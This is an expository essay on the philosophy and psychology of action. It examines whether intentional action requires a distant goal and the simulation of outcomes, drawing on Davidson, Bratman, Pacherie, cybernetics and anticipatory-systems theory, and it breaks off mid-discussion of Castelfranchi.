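# Does intentional action require modelling a distant goal and simulating actions before choosing?

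## What does the claim say, and what would count as a requirement?

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, such as posting a letter, as opposed to sneezing, tripping on a kerb or getting wet in the rain. Philosophers of action ask what makes the difference, and psychologists ask which processes in the head produce it. One familiar answer to both questions is that acting on purpose means having a future state of affairs in mind, working out what each available action would lead to, and taking the action whose predicted result fits best. The usual contrast is with evolution, which has produced wings and eyes that suit their uses remarkably well without having any result in mind or predicting anything. This answer contains several claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest.

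### Four claims in one example

A woman wants to be on an island by Saturday evening. The ferry leaves from a shallow harbour, and the captain sails early when the tide is falling to avoid running aground. She looks up the tides, works out that her usual bus would get her to the quay ten minutes after the ferry left, and takes the previous bus.

She represents a goal, being on the island. A goal here means a state of affairs that she has in mind and that directs her behaviour towards bringing it about. The goal is distant, several steps and some hours away from the bus stop. She predicts the result of each candidate action, in this case taking each bus. Her predictions change her choice, because she would have taken the usual bus if high water had fallen at six. On the view in question, acting intentionally involves all four of these features.

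Definitions in the research literature often combine representing a goal with predicting the effects of actions. *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, a study of how Tonkean macaques understand human actions, says that researchers in the field rarely define their terms. It adopts a definition on which goal-directed behaviour comes mainly from internally represented goals rather than from outside stimuli, and which also includes prediction, control, and knowledge of what one's actions cause. An animal could meet the first part of this definition without meeting the second.

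A thermostat registers the difference between the room's temperature and the setting on its dial, and switches the heating accordingly. On a loose notion of representation, the setting is a goal because it directs the device towards bringing about a certain temperature, though on a stricter notion, a dial setting doesn't represent anything. Either way, the thermostat responds only to the present difference. It doesn't forecast the room's temperature an hour ahead or compare alternative actions. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2024) uses control systems of this sort, including thermostats and self-driving cars, as the computational model for agency in general.

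A salmon swimming upstream may reach a distant result without having it as a goal. Suppose the fish only turns into the current and follows the scent of the stream where it hatched, and this reliably brings it to a spawning ground weeks later. Breeding is then the function of the journey, the effect that explains why the behaviour persisted across generations, even if neither the fish nor anything else has breeding in mind. Whether real salmon are this simple is a question for biologists, but the example only has to be coherent to show that behaviour can have a distant result without the animal representing it.

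A woman in a waiting room is tapping the table. She knows she is doing it and would stop if asked, so it isn't a tic. But she isn't tapping to achieve anything, and it seems unlikely that she compared tapping with keeping still and forecast the results of each. If she is tapping on purpose, this is an apparent counterexample to the second, third and fourth claims, and the first holds only if the tapping itself can count as her goal.

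A chess player in a slow tournament game seems to meet every part of the claim. She is aiming for a win some thirty moves off, and she considers candidate moves, predicts the replies, and chooses on the basis of those predictions. If she calculates three variations but then plays the move she had settled on over breakfast, her predictions have not affected her choice. If she is playing a one-minute game and moves on the look of the position, the win is just as distant, but she predicts little or nothing.

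### Predicting an outcome and looking up a score

Something still selects the fast player's moves, and three terms help to say what it might be.

A forward model is an internal model that takes a state and a possible action and predicts the resulting state. In symbols, *f*(*s*, *a*) = *s′*. For the woman with the ferry to catch, *s* is a Saturday afternoon with a falling tide, *a* is taking the usual bus, and *s′* is an empty quay. An agent simulates when it runs such a model on an action it has not performed, to learn the likely outcome. An agent that chooses by simulation runs *f* once for each action open to it, gives each predicted state a value *V*(*s′*), and takes the action whose predicted state has the highest value.

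A cached value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is a stored score for taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent learns it from past results and uses it without predicting the outcome each time. A man who has made the same crossing every Saturday for years may take the early bus because doing so has gone well before, without picturing the quay.

On an ordinary Saturday, the two travellers behave the same way at the bus stop. But if the ferry company announces that the boat will now wait for the later bus, the woman's prediction for that bus changes as soon as she hears the news, and her choice can change with it. The man's score for the early bus stays the same until he makes further trips. He could stop to think about the announcement, but then he would no longer be relying on the score. It still seems natural to say that both of them catch the bus on purpose, so it isn't obvious that an action must be chosen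 by simulation rather than from a cached value to be intentional.

### What "intention" refers to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins by distinguishing three ways of talking about intention. On Tuesday, the woman intends to go to the island on Saturday, which is an intention for the future. On Saturday, she leaves early with the intention of catching the ferry, which is her aim in leaving early. She also boards the bus intentionally, which describes how she boards it.

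One of these uses can apply without the others. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, so that there is an intention but apparently no action yet. Someone may wave an arm intentionally without having planned to. The encyclopedia also describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On its account, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither wanted nor intended to poison anybody. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book on intention influenced much of this discussion, thought it implausible that the word simply has several meanings. Philosophers still disagree about what unites the uses and whether an intention is a separate mental state at all.

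The four claims look more or less plausible depending on which use of "intention" a writer starts from. An intention for the future is by definition about something ahead, so a writer who takes it as the model will see every intention as aimed at something distant. A writer who starts from the intention with which someone acts will always find a further aim, because that is what the phrase refers to. Acting intentionally does not guarantee a distant goal or a further aim, and the question about requirements is mainly about this use.

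In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, as a belief that the ferry leaves at six is about the ferry. Intentions have this property, but so do beliefs and memories that involve no purpose. Showing that a system has internal states about the world therefore does not show that it does anything on purpose.

Intentions also differ in when the agent is to act. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, define a distal intention as an intention to do something later, such as go to the pub tomorrow. A proximal intention is an intention to act straightaway, such as leave the office for the pub now, or to continue what one is already doing. Other philosophers draw similar distinctions under other names (future-directed and present-directed, prospective and immediate, prior intention and intention in action). *Perception is not all-purpose*,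 a paper on how perception depends on what one intends to do, notes that these pairs are not quite equivalent, but that in each pair the intention to act now starts the movement.

Distal and proximal intentions are both settled. Brozzo (2021) illustrates this in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present* with the example of catching a bus. A person can rationally want both to catch the 3:10 bus and to dawdle until 3:15, but she can't rationally intend both if she knows that she can't do both. Brozzo doubts that there are two kinds of intention. Someone who intends to raise an arm in ten minutes, and who keeps track of the time, will in ten minutes intend to raise it now, and a single persisting state could account for both the planning and the movement. On that view, "distal" and "proximal" are still useful labels for the same intention at different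 times.

A distal intention is an intention to act later, whereas a distant goal is a result that lies far off. A person can intend today to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, and have no purpose beyond the blink. A person who plants an acorn has a proximal intention and a goal that is decades away. Some psychologists use "proximal" and "distal" for means and ends instead. In *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, a person has a proximal intent to pull the trigger and, at the same moment, a distal intent to kill the neighbour. In this report, the two words refer to acting now and acting later.

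### Three meanings of "requires"

emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* quotes a passage from Tomasello's book *The Evolution of Agency* that describes a level of executive control over behaviour. This level "requires individuals to cognitively simulate" their own possible actions, the obstacles to them and their probable outcomes. "Requires" could mean any of three things here, and each would need different evidence to support it.

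The claim might state part of what intention is, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. A requirement of this sort has no exceptions, so one clear case of intentional action without simulation would refute the claim, even if the case is imaginary, as long as it is coherent. Finding many cases where intentional action and simulation occur together would do little to support the claim, since every known agent that intends anything also needs water, and needing water is not part of intending.

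The evidence here is mostly argument and example, supplemented by studies of ordinary usage. Mele and colleagues gave 197 people short stories about simple actions and asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, a student in an experiment presses whichever of two buttons he feels like pressing. The statement that he intended to press it averaged 6.27, and the statement that he pressed it intentionally averaged 6.28. This counts against philosophers who tie the ordinary notion of intention to planning and reasoning about means, since the student does almost none of either. The evidence is weaker than the figures suggest, because each participant rated both statements about the same action and may have matched one answer to the other. Other findings suggest that prediction matters. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*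 lists an actor's ability to foresee consequences, along with belief, desire and skill, among the things that matter to an intentional act. But foreseeing what one act will do requires less than comparing the predicted results of several. Surveys also cannot show whether the student's brain simulated the button press.

That last question belongs to the second sense, in which "requires" describes how known agents work. Experiments on animals and people and recordings from their brains bear on it, but thought experiments about robots do not. An exception in one species would narrow the claim without refuting it. Tomasello's theory is largely of this kind. He thinks the first vertebrates had a simple control system that could only go ahead with an action or hold back, and that the first mammals had a further level on which the animal decides between possibilities that it represents. He holds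 that children begin to simulate possible actions and their likely results at 9 to 12 months. The evidence is indirect. In emptywheel's summary of the book, a squirrel that has spotted a nut on a lower branch looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then at the nut again, and Tomasello takes it to be weighing a jump against a detour. The glances fit that reading, but they would also fit an animal that was still gathering information about the branch.

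The theory is also partly a choice of terminology. Tomasello calls the lizard's kind of control "goal-directed" and reserves "intentional" for the squirrel's. On his usage, intentional agents simulate more or less by definition, so experiments can only show which animals are intentional agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, sees a related difficulty in philosophy, where writers have tended to treat human intentional action as the model case and have then struggled to give a positive account of simpler agents.

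In the third sense, simulation is the efficient way to get a result. A builder who needs a seaworthy hull can launch a hundred different hulls and copy the ones that stay afloat, or can calculate which design will float and build that one. Launching and copying is selective optimisation, which means producing variants, trying them in the world and keeping those that do well. Calculating is predictive optimisation, which means predicting which option will do well before trying any. Raymond Douglas draws this distinction in the essay *Optimisation*, with pairs such as bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics and a hacker who looks for a way into a secure system. Some cases, such as dog breeding, are mixtures of the two. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* makes the same contrast between actual and modelled consequences. The line is not perfectly sharp. Some readers of Douglas's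 essay suggested that prediction is itself a kind of internal selection, in which the failures happen in the model. Douglas also counts behaviour as predictive when the designer made the prediction, which would put the thermostat on the predictive side even though it forecasts nothing.

The efficiency claim depends on how many trials each method needs, how much is lost in a failed trial, how accurate the model is and how long it takes to run. The answer may well vary from task to task. Efficiency could also explain why the second claim is true, if it is. In *Agency and Intentionality*, Tomasello (2025) starts from the point that nature cannot prepare an organism for every contingency. If simulation is an efficient way to handle the rest, many animals may have come to rely on it without its being part of what an intention is. Douglas makes the stronger claim that predictive optimisers intend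 the outcomes they reach, while the products of selection need not. This claim is about the nature of intention, so it needs an argument beyond the efficiency of simulation.

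## Must an intentional action serve a distant goal?

Someone who flips a switch to light a room has a goal only a fraction of a second away, and someone who flips it for fun may have no goal beyond the flipping. If both act intentionally, intentional action doesn't require a distant goal. Philosophers of action have argued about what an intention is and how it relates to the action, but seldom about how distant the goal must be. The future matters much more in some of their theories than in others.

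### Acting for a reason

Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), was the starting point for many later philosophers. Davidson argues that an agent who acts for a reason must have a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and must believe that what he is doing is an action of that kind. He calls this pair the "primary reason" and holds that it causes the action. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. Unknown to him, he also alerts a prowler. For Davidson, these are one action under two descriptions, but the man does not alert the prowler intentionally, because alerting the prowler was no part of his reason.

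The causal condition is there because people often have reasons they don't act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry wants both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and he could get either at Gus the Barber. He goes there for the haircut. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but on the causal account, his desire for a haircut is his reason because it caused him to go.

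The agent need not want anything distant. Davidson counts passing fancies that prompt a single act as favourable attitudes, along with lifelong traits and public goals. When someone answers "Why did you do that?" with "For no reason", Davidson takes this to mean that the person had no reason beyond wanting to do it. The woman who taps the table in the waiting room meets both conditions if she feels like tapping and knows that she is tapping. Her goal is then the tapping itself. She also need not have compared tapping with anything else, since Davidson doesn't think that people deliberate whenever they act intentionally. He requires only that they have attitudes from which they could have reasoned to the action.

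Objecting that this want explains nothing, because we infer it from the fact that she tapped on purpose, wouldn't support the view that intentional action needs a distant goal. Davidson himself grants that such a reason gives minimal information. But if we take the want away, she has even less of a goal, and she is still tapping on purpose.

Davidson's 1963 account had a gap that he came to see as serious. He had argued that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" only redescribes James's going to church in terms of his reason, and doesn't name a state of James. But a man may intend to build a squirrel house without having bought a board or even deliberated about it, and then there is no action yet to redescribe. In a 1978 paper, Davidson called this "pure intending" and accepted that it is a state of the agent. He also argued that the same state is present during many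 actions. When he writes the word "action", he writes the "a" intending to write the other letters, and his attitude towards the unfinished word hardly differs from the one he had just before he began. Looking back, he wrote that he had expected to explain intending easily in terms of acting with an intention, but had come to see intending as the basic notion on which the others depend.

In Davidson's writing example, the goal is only to finish a six-letter word, so the example doesn't show that intentions must aim at something distant. He makes the point about actions that take some time or need preparatory steps, and in the same paper he says that we perform many intentional actions without first forming an intention to perform them.

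### Being under way

Elizabeth Anscombe did not think that the future-directed use of "intend" called for a separate inner state. Someone cracking eggs, asked why, might reply "I'm making an omelette" or "I'm going to make an omelette", and Anscombe denied that there is a sharp distinction between the two kinds of reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Michael Thompson developed this into the theory that intending to do something is being in progress towards doing it intentionally, even if the progress is so slight that it would be odd to mention it. Ordinary English is some evidence for this, since we can say today that a friend "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" though he hasn't left the house. Being in progress doesn't guarantee success, since a man can be crossing the road when a car hits him at the first step.

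If Thompson is right, the future involved in an intention is the unfinished part of an action. Someone who intends to go to a conference next month is at a very early stage of that action, while someone writing the last letter of a word has nearly finished. A goal doesn't have to be any particular distance away for the action to count as intentional. On this theory, there is also no need for an inner representation that comes first and then sets the body moving.

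Some cases are awkward for Thompson's theory. A woman who intends to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turning. If she is no longer in progress towards walking home by the shortest route, she intends something she isn't on the way to doing. If she is still in progress, it is towards something that has become impossible, and it is hard to say what makes her steps part of that attempt unless she has the shortest route in mind. Other intentions don't specify a particular action that could be in progress, such as the intention not to get hit by a car on the way home, or to have either a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both. The encyclopedia treats these cases as problems for the theory but doesn't declare it refuted. The wrong turning seems to me the hardest for Thompson, though it only supports the claim that agents represent goals, which could be as near as the next corner.

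### Intentions as plans

People can wave an arm on purpose without having planned to, so not every intentional action carries out an earlier intention. According to the encyclopedia, the usual way to account for such actions comes from John Searle. He distinguishes a prior intention, which comes before the action, from an intention in action, which is an intention to be doing the thing now. Someone who waves on impulse has only an intention in action. They intend the waving itself, so the action is intentional even though it serves no distant goal.

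Michael Bratman starts with intentions for the future and asks what people gain from having them. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) gives the example of someone who has decided to attend a conference. She stops weighing up whether to go and starts to think about means, such as travel, a room and the conference fee. If a friend invites her to spend the same weekend in the mountains, her intention rules the trip out unless she reconsiders going to the conference. Intentions, unlike mere desires, filter options in this way, so she doesn't have to consider every possibility afresh.

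Bratman used the filter against Davidson, who by 1978 had identified intending with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Suppose two options are equally good. If intending one means judging it better than the other, the agent can't intend either. If it means judging it no worse, she can intend both, even when she knows she can't do both. Something other than how good the options look has to settle the matter, and for Bratman that is the commitment involved in a plan. Plans also let people decide in advance for moments when they won't be able to think clearly, and coordinate with other people and with their own later actions.

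Bratman's theory gives the future a larger part in intention than any other theory discussed here, but he does not say that every intentional action belongs to a plan. He makes room for spontaneous action, and in later work he allows that there may be intentional action without any intention. His critics see this as a weakness because they think a theory of intention should explain what intending to go to a conference has in common with waving intentionally. If they are right, the theory leaves out something about immediate actions such as waving, but that gives no reason to think that a wave needs a distant goal.

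### Actions with nothing further in view

Some philosophers have tried to define doing something intentionally as doing it in order to do something else. Idle actions are an obvious difficulty because they serve no further purpose. Actions done for their own sake are another. A man might catch a bus to get to a dance hall and go to the hall to dance, but dance for its own sake. If dancing intentionally required a further purpose, that purpose would require another, and the series could never stop.

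George Wilson and Carl Ginet repaired the definition by weakening it. Their version requires only that the agent intend what he is doing to promote *or constitute* the action in question. The dancer intends his steps to constitute dancing, and the woman in the waiting room intends her finger movements to constitute tapping. On this definition, every intentional action still has a purpose, but the purpose can be the action itself.

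Someone who thinks intentional action requires a distant goal could reply that idle actions have hidden goals, and some probably do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* (2002) gives the example of idle, unnoticed finger movements whose goal is to get rid of a sweet wrapper. But that goal is perhaps a second away. Having such a goal also would not be enough to make the movement intentional. The same entry describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider that controls its legs to get across a table, and classes the spider's walk as purposeful activity, a lower grade than intentional action.

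The man who pumps poisoned water into the house raises a different problem. He foresees the deaths, but poisoning the household is neither his immediate nor his distant goal, and he would still pump if the water were clean. If he poisons the household intentionally, then people can do things intentionally without aiming at them. Foresight seems to matter, because the man who flipped the light switch without knowing about the prowler did not intentionally alert the prowler. But foreseeing the deaths doesn't change the pumper's choice, and that is largely why he is at fault.

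Some people will prefer to say that he poisons the household knowingly and that only the pumping is intentional. The encyclopedia's entry on intention disagrees, but it holds that anything a person does intentionally without intending it must be a foreseen or desired consequence of something he does intend. It treats this condition as necessary but not sufficient. Whether an intentional action must serve a distant goal doesn't depend on which view is right, since the case of idle tapping doesn't involve side effects.

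### One errand at three levels

Bratman's plans and Searle's intentions in action may describe different stages of the same behaviour. Pacherie (2006) sets out a three-level model in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*. In *The phenomenology of action* (2008), she revises it and calls the levels distal, proximal and motor, taking the first two names from the philosopher Alfred Mele. She uses the example of going to the hairdresser to show how the levels fit together.

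On Monday, a man forms a distal intention to go to the hairdresser later in the week. He represents the action by a general description because he doesn't yet know where he will be then or which bus will suit him. A distal intention can concern the next hour or a time after retirement, and it has to fit his beliefs and other plans. He exercises what Pacherie calls rational control by checking that each step has succeeded before he starts the next, and by watching for side effects that would give him reason to change course or give up. She gives the example of someone who means to surprise a friend by arriving on time for once, finds that he would have to drive recklessly through crowded streets, and postpones the surprise.

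On Thursday, the man forms a proximal intention, which ties the plan to what he can see. He must take *this* bus, get off at *that* stop and push *this* door. Tying a plan to what the agent sees can go wrong. Someone who intends to get rid of the armchair he inherited from his uncle can't see that it was inherited, so he must first recognise it as the red one by the fireplace. Proximal intentions work at the speed of conscious perception and thought, and they control the action in the situation as the agent perceives it. A tennis player returning a fast serve has very little time for such control.

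To push the door, the man also needs a motor intention, which represents the door in terms of the movements required to reach it and the shape his hand must take. Even movements at this level depend on what the person means to do next, since people pick up the same cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down. But people correct these movements too fast for conscious control. Pacherie describes an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which people pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped or changed colour as they began to move. They were told to follow the target if it only jumped, and to stop if it changed colour, even if it also jumped. When it did both, in a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, their hands went to the new position instead of stopping. She takes this to show that motor intentions are partly outside the control of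 proximal intentions.

The higher intentions persist as the lower ones take over. Bratman, by contrast, holds that a present-directed intention replaces a future-directed one when the time comes to act. Pacherie gave rational control to the proximal level in 2006 but moved it to the distal level in 2008. On the later version, the man's plan to get his hair cut is still active while he pushes the door.

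But she doesn't think that every action involves all three levels. When a colleague knocks at noon and suggests lunch, she says yes and follows him to the cafeteria. She may have deliberated for a minute, but she had no distal intention separate from her intention to go now. When she is absorbed in a difficult sentence and reaches for her cigarettes, she may have no proximal intention either until she notices what she is doing and decides to carry on. In the 2008 paper, she defines an action in the minimal sense as a bodily movement together with the motor intention that causes and guides it. An *intentional* action is a minimal action together with the proximal intention that causes and guides it, and neither definition includes a distal intention.

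Her definition may be too strict about the cigarettes. The blog post *Which actions?* points out that people often act spontaneously, without conscious reflection, and are unquestionably the agents of those actions. It extends the point to skilled and emotional actions. Someone might still be the agent of a movement without performing it intentionally. But relaxing the definition to include the unnoticed cigarette would move it further from requiring a distant goal.

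### The suitor who sinks to his knees

The short-range levels also help with an early problem for the causal account. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They cause the movement, but he doesn't let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", and he gave up hope of saying what the right way is without circularity.

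Mylopoulos and Pacherie borrow a gentler case, in which John intends to get down on his knees and propose marriage. When he reaches his beloved, emotion overcomes him, his legs go weak and he sinks to his knees. He has a distant goal and a plan, and his intention helped to put his body in exactly the planned position, but the kneeling was something that happened to him.

On their diagnosis, many such cases lack a motor intention. John's intention to kneel produced the emotion that weakened his legs, but he never had a motor representation of kneeling that set and adjusted the movement. This adds some detail to Frankfurt's older idea that an agent must guide a movement while it is happening. It also avoids a difficulty with Mele's proposal that the intention must cause the action with no other action of the agent's in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry on action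 observes, muscles contract before a limb moves, and if contracting them counts as something the agent does, most ordinary movements would fail Mele's test.

The diagnosis doesn't cover every case. Davidson also describes a man who shoots at someone and misses, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. There was nothing wrong with the man's motor intention, and the problem arose only after the bullet left the gun. A common answer is that a result counts as intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent planned. The diagnosis may also have trouble with motor intentions themselves. Mylopoulos and Pacherie require "appropriate" motor intentions, but John's panic could conceivably set off a motor programme for kneeling that then runs smoothly. To exclude this case, they would have to say how a motor intention must arise from a proximal one, which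 is the original problem on a smaller scale.

Even so, the suitor's case shows that someone can have a distant goal and get a matching result without acting intentionally. The problem arises in the second or so it takes him to reach the floor, and adding to his plans for married life wouldn't fix it.

### Are motor intentions really intentions?

In *Motor Intentions*, Brozzo objects that some of what Pacherie calls motor intentions aren't genuine intentions. Genuine intentions, she argues, should be open to reason. An agent should be able to become conscious of what they represent and connect them with her other attitudes. They should also be consistent with each other and with the agent's beliefs. If they aren't, the agent should count as irrational, like an academic who intends both to spend a leisurely day out and to finish her paper that day.

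Brozzo's evidence is an experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod. People moved a stylus to a target while seeing only a line on a computer screen, which the experimenters distorted so that it didn't match the hand's path. When the distortion was small, people automatically corrected for it and reached the target, but they seemed unaware of how their hands had actually moved. So the state guiding a person's hand could specify one path while she believed her hand was taking another. This mismatch would not make her irrational, so Brozzo concludes that the state was not an intention. Brozzo still accepts a narrower class of motor intentions whose contents people can become aware of, such as the intention to reach towards the target.

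Mylopoulos and Pacherie accept that their use of "intention" is unorthodox, but say that more than terminology would be at stake only if motor intentions regularly led people to act against their higher intentions. Higher intentions constrain which motor intentions form, and monitoring at all three levels normally catches discrepancies, so motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly. This defends the model well, but it defends the use of "intention" less well. The small shifts of posture that keep someone upright as she reaches for a shelf also fit in with her plans, and it would be strange to call each of them an intention.

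The disagreement between Brozzo and Pacherie matters little to whether an intentional action must serve a distant goal. If Brozzo is right, the most detailed intentions are a little coarser than Pacherie thought, but they still include a pianist's intention to alternate two keys with thumb and middle finger, which concerns the next moment of a trill.

### What distance adds

An agent who had only proximal intentions, which concern what to do now, could still act intentionally. She could wave, dance, and say yes to lunch on purpose. But without distal intentions, which concern what to do later, she would differ greatly from an agent who plans. She could not promise to be at a conference in June, or buy boards this week for a squirrel house she means to build next month, and other people could not rely on her plans when making their own.

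The counterexamples don't rule out a weaker claim, that only an agent who is able to have distant goals can act intentionally, even if not every intentional action serves one. The people who wave, tap and dance in these examples are all adults who also book trains and make appointments. A long tradition in philosophy treats intentional action as an exercise of reason, and someone in that tradition might hold that these idle actions are intentional partly because the people could have fitted them into a plan. But the claim still needs an argument that acting intentionally requires the ability to have distant goals. On the face of it, a creature could fit an action to what it perceives, and adjust it along the way, without being able to decide anything about next week.

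## How can a predicted outcome decide what is done now?

Even a goal only a second away lies in the future. When a man flips a switch to light a room, the light comes on after his finger has moved, so the light can't have caused the movement. The woman who leaves home early to be on an island by evening raises the same difficulty. She seems to act now because of something that will happen later, but causes don't come after their effects.

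The usual answer is that the cause is a state the agent is already in. Before the man moves, he has the lit room in mind, and having it in mind can cause a movement in the ordinary way. If the bulb is dead, he still flips the switch, but the room never lights up. A lit room can't have caused that movement, and there is no reason to think the movement has a different cause when the bulb works.

This explains how a goal can have effects before anyone reaches it, but not how having a result in mind leads to one movement rather than another, or whether the agent has to predict anything. Several theories offer a mechanism, and some rely on prediction much more than others.

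### Steering by error

The philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the study of the purposes of things, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that teleology had fallen into disrepute mainly because people took it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. They thought that scientists, in rejecting that idea, had also discarded the useful notion of purpose.

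Their paper came out of war work. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the behaving thing has some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target qualifies, but a clock doesn't, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose. Negative feedback usually steers such behaviour, with the remaining error used to correct the movement. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses that purpose, not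 a series of muscle contractions, and the corrections follow automatically. If the corrections overshoot, each swing is wider than the last. The paper compares this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills.

In this scheme, behaviour can be purposeful without prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to and shows no sign of predicting where a moving source is heading, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. Both count as purposeful. The cat's prediction also requires less than simulation, because the cat could forecast the mouse's path without comparing the results of several actions of its own.

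The torpedo can steer by signals from its target because the target already exists. A man who means to build a squirrel house gets no signals from the unbuilt house, so he needs something in his own head to measure the error against.

### Hammering a nail

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) proposed a unit of behaviour with such an internal standard, the test-operate-test-exit loop. They offered it in place of the reflex arc, in which a stimulus triggers a response. A man driving a nail into a wall looks to see whether the head is flush with the surface (test). If it sticks out, he hits it (operate) and looks again (test). When it is flush, he stops (exit). Castelfranchi (2022) points out in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* that the goal in this example is a mental image that the man compares with what he sees.

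The book's opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, describes the problem that Miller and his co-authors wanted to solve. The psychologist Edward Tolman had argued that rats form something like a map of their surroundings. His critic Edwin Guthrie replied that this theory left the rat "buried in thought", because a map showing where the food is doesn't make the rat move. They sided with Tolman but thought that nobody had answered Guthrie properly. The loop offers an answer, since a failed test sets off an operation. The man's knowledge of the nail leads to action because a mismatch between the nail and his image of a flush one starts the hammering.

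The agent can leave most of the operation unspecified until starting it. In the chapter's example, someone decides while brushing her teeth to answer her letters after lunch. She doesn't need to think yet about what to write or where the stamps are, because the name of the activity is enough to get her started later, and she works out the details as she reaches them.

Like the thermostat, the man with the hammer doesn't have to forecast anything. He can hit the nail and check whether it still sticks out. But the loop by itself doesn't choose between operations, because he can't decide between a hammer and the heel of his shoe just by seeing that the nail sticks out.

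### From the idea of a result to a movement

Ideomotor theory, which William James helped popularize in the nineteenth century, connects results with movements more directly. A baby waves an arm, hits a rattle and hears a noise. After enough repetitions, the association also works in the other direction, and thinking of the noise tends to trigger the movement. An adult who wants a doorbell to ring may not need to work out what to do, because the idea of the ringing is enough to make them press the button.

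The cause here is again a present state, but the association runs from a result to an action, the reverse of a forward model. An agent could therefore act on the idea of a result without simulating anything. But it couldn't use that association alone to discover that ringing the bell will also wake the baby. To discover that, it would have to start from pressing the bell and predict what else would happen.

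The theory also has to explain why people can think about movements without making them. Most of us can imagine throwing a plate and still put it away, so something must hold the movement back. *An Active Inference view of cognitive control* (Pezzulo, 2012) mentions a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who could not stop himself from making the hand movements he imagined. A single patient can't establish the theory, but this is what one would expect if imagined and actual movements begin in much the same way.

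### A model of what comes next

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, asked more generally how a system that contains a predictive model behaves differently from one that doesn't. In *Anticipatory Systems*, Rosen (2012) writes that, strictly speaking, a system is anticipatory if its present changes depend on future circumstances, and that scientists have excluded such systems because they would violate causality. But many organisms have internal models of themselves and their surroundings, and use these models' predictions to control what they do now. An organism with a good model behaves in many ways as if the future were affecting it. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, an introduction to the theory, confirms that nothing in the theory violates causality.

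Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, puts this into an equation. With slightly simplified symbols, it reads

*x*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *x*\*(*t* + 1, *t*)).

Here *x*(*t*) is the system's state at time *t*, and *x*\*(*t* + 1, *t*) is the state it anticipates, at time *t*, for one step later. The anticipated state has two time indices because an anticipation exists at one time and is about another. For example, a person may expect one thing of Christmas Day on 23 December and something different on 24 December. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation exists at time *t*. If the real later state replaced the anticipated one there, the later state would be helping to produce itself.

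In her preface to the second edition of Rosen's book, his daughter Judith writes that for living things the future is as powerful a cause of present behaviour as the past. Taken literally, this doesn't follow from Rosen's theory. A gardener who expects frost covers her seedlings whether or not the frost comes, so her action is caused by her expectation rather than by the later weather.

Rosen's category is also wide. He thought that much of biology, down to molecules, relies on models in his sense, and he was interested in the effects of having a model whether or not it was a good one. A tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten might qualify, because short days reliably come before cold weather and the tree responds to them before the cold arrives. Since trees don't do things on purpose, having a predictive model in this broad sense isn't enough for intentional action. Chrisley suggests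 that a state is an anticipation if it guides behaviour in the way that anticipations typically do, as when someone puts out a hand to catch a ball that hasn't arrived yet. This rules out a stone that somebody merely decides to regard as anticipating things, but it isn't clear that it rules out the tree.

He also points out, more importantly for action, that what a system does changes its surroundings, which determine what it senses next. To predict what it will sense, it must therefore take its own behaviour into account. For example, a woman who wants to know how a conversation will go has to consider what she is going to say. She is then predicting the consequences of her own actions, which the cat chasing the mouse might never need to do.

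### Castelfranchi's three kinds of purposiveness

Behaviour can look equally well aimed even when its causes are very different. Castelfranchi distinguishes three cases, which he calls mere functions, anticipatory classifiers and true goals.

Suppose the people in a village boil their water because they like tea. The habit lasts and spreads because they fall ill less often than their neighbours. Preventing illness is then a mere function of boiling the water, just as breeding was a mere function of the salmon's journey. The villagers' own goal is to make tea. Castelfranchi stresses that agents with goals of their own can also serve functions they know nothing about.

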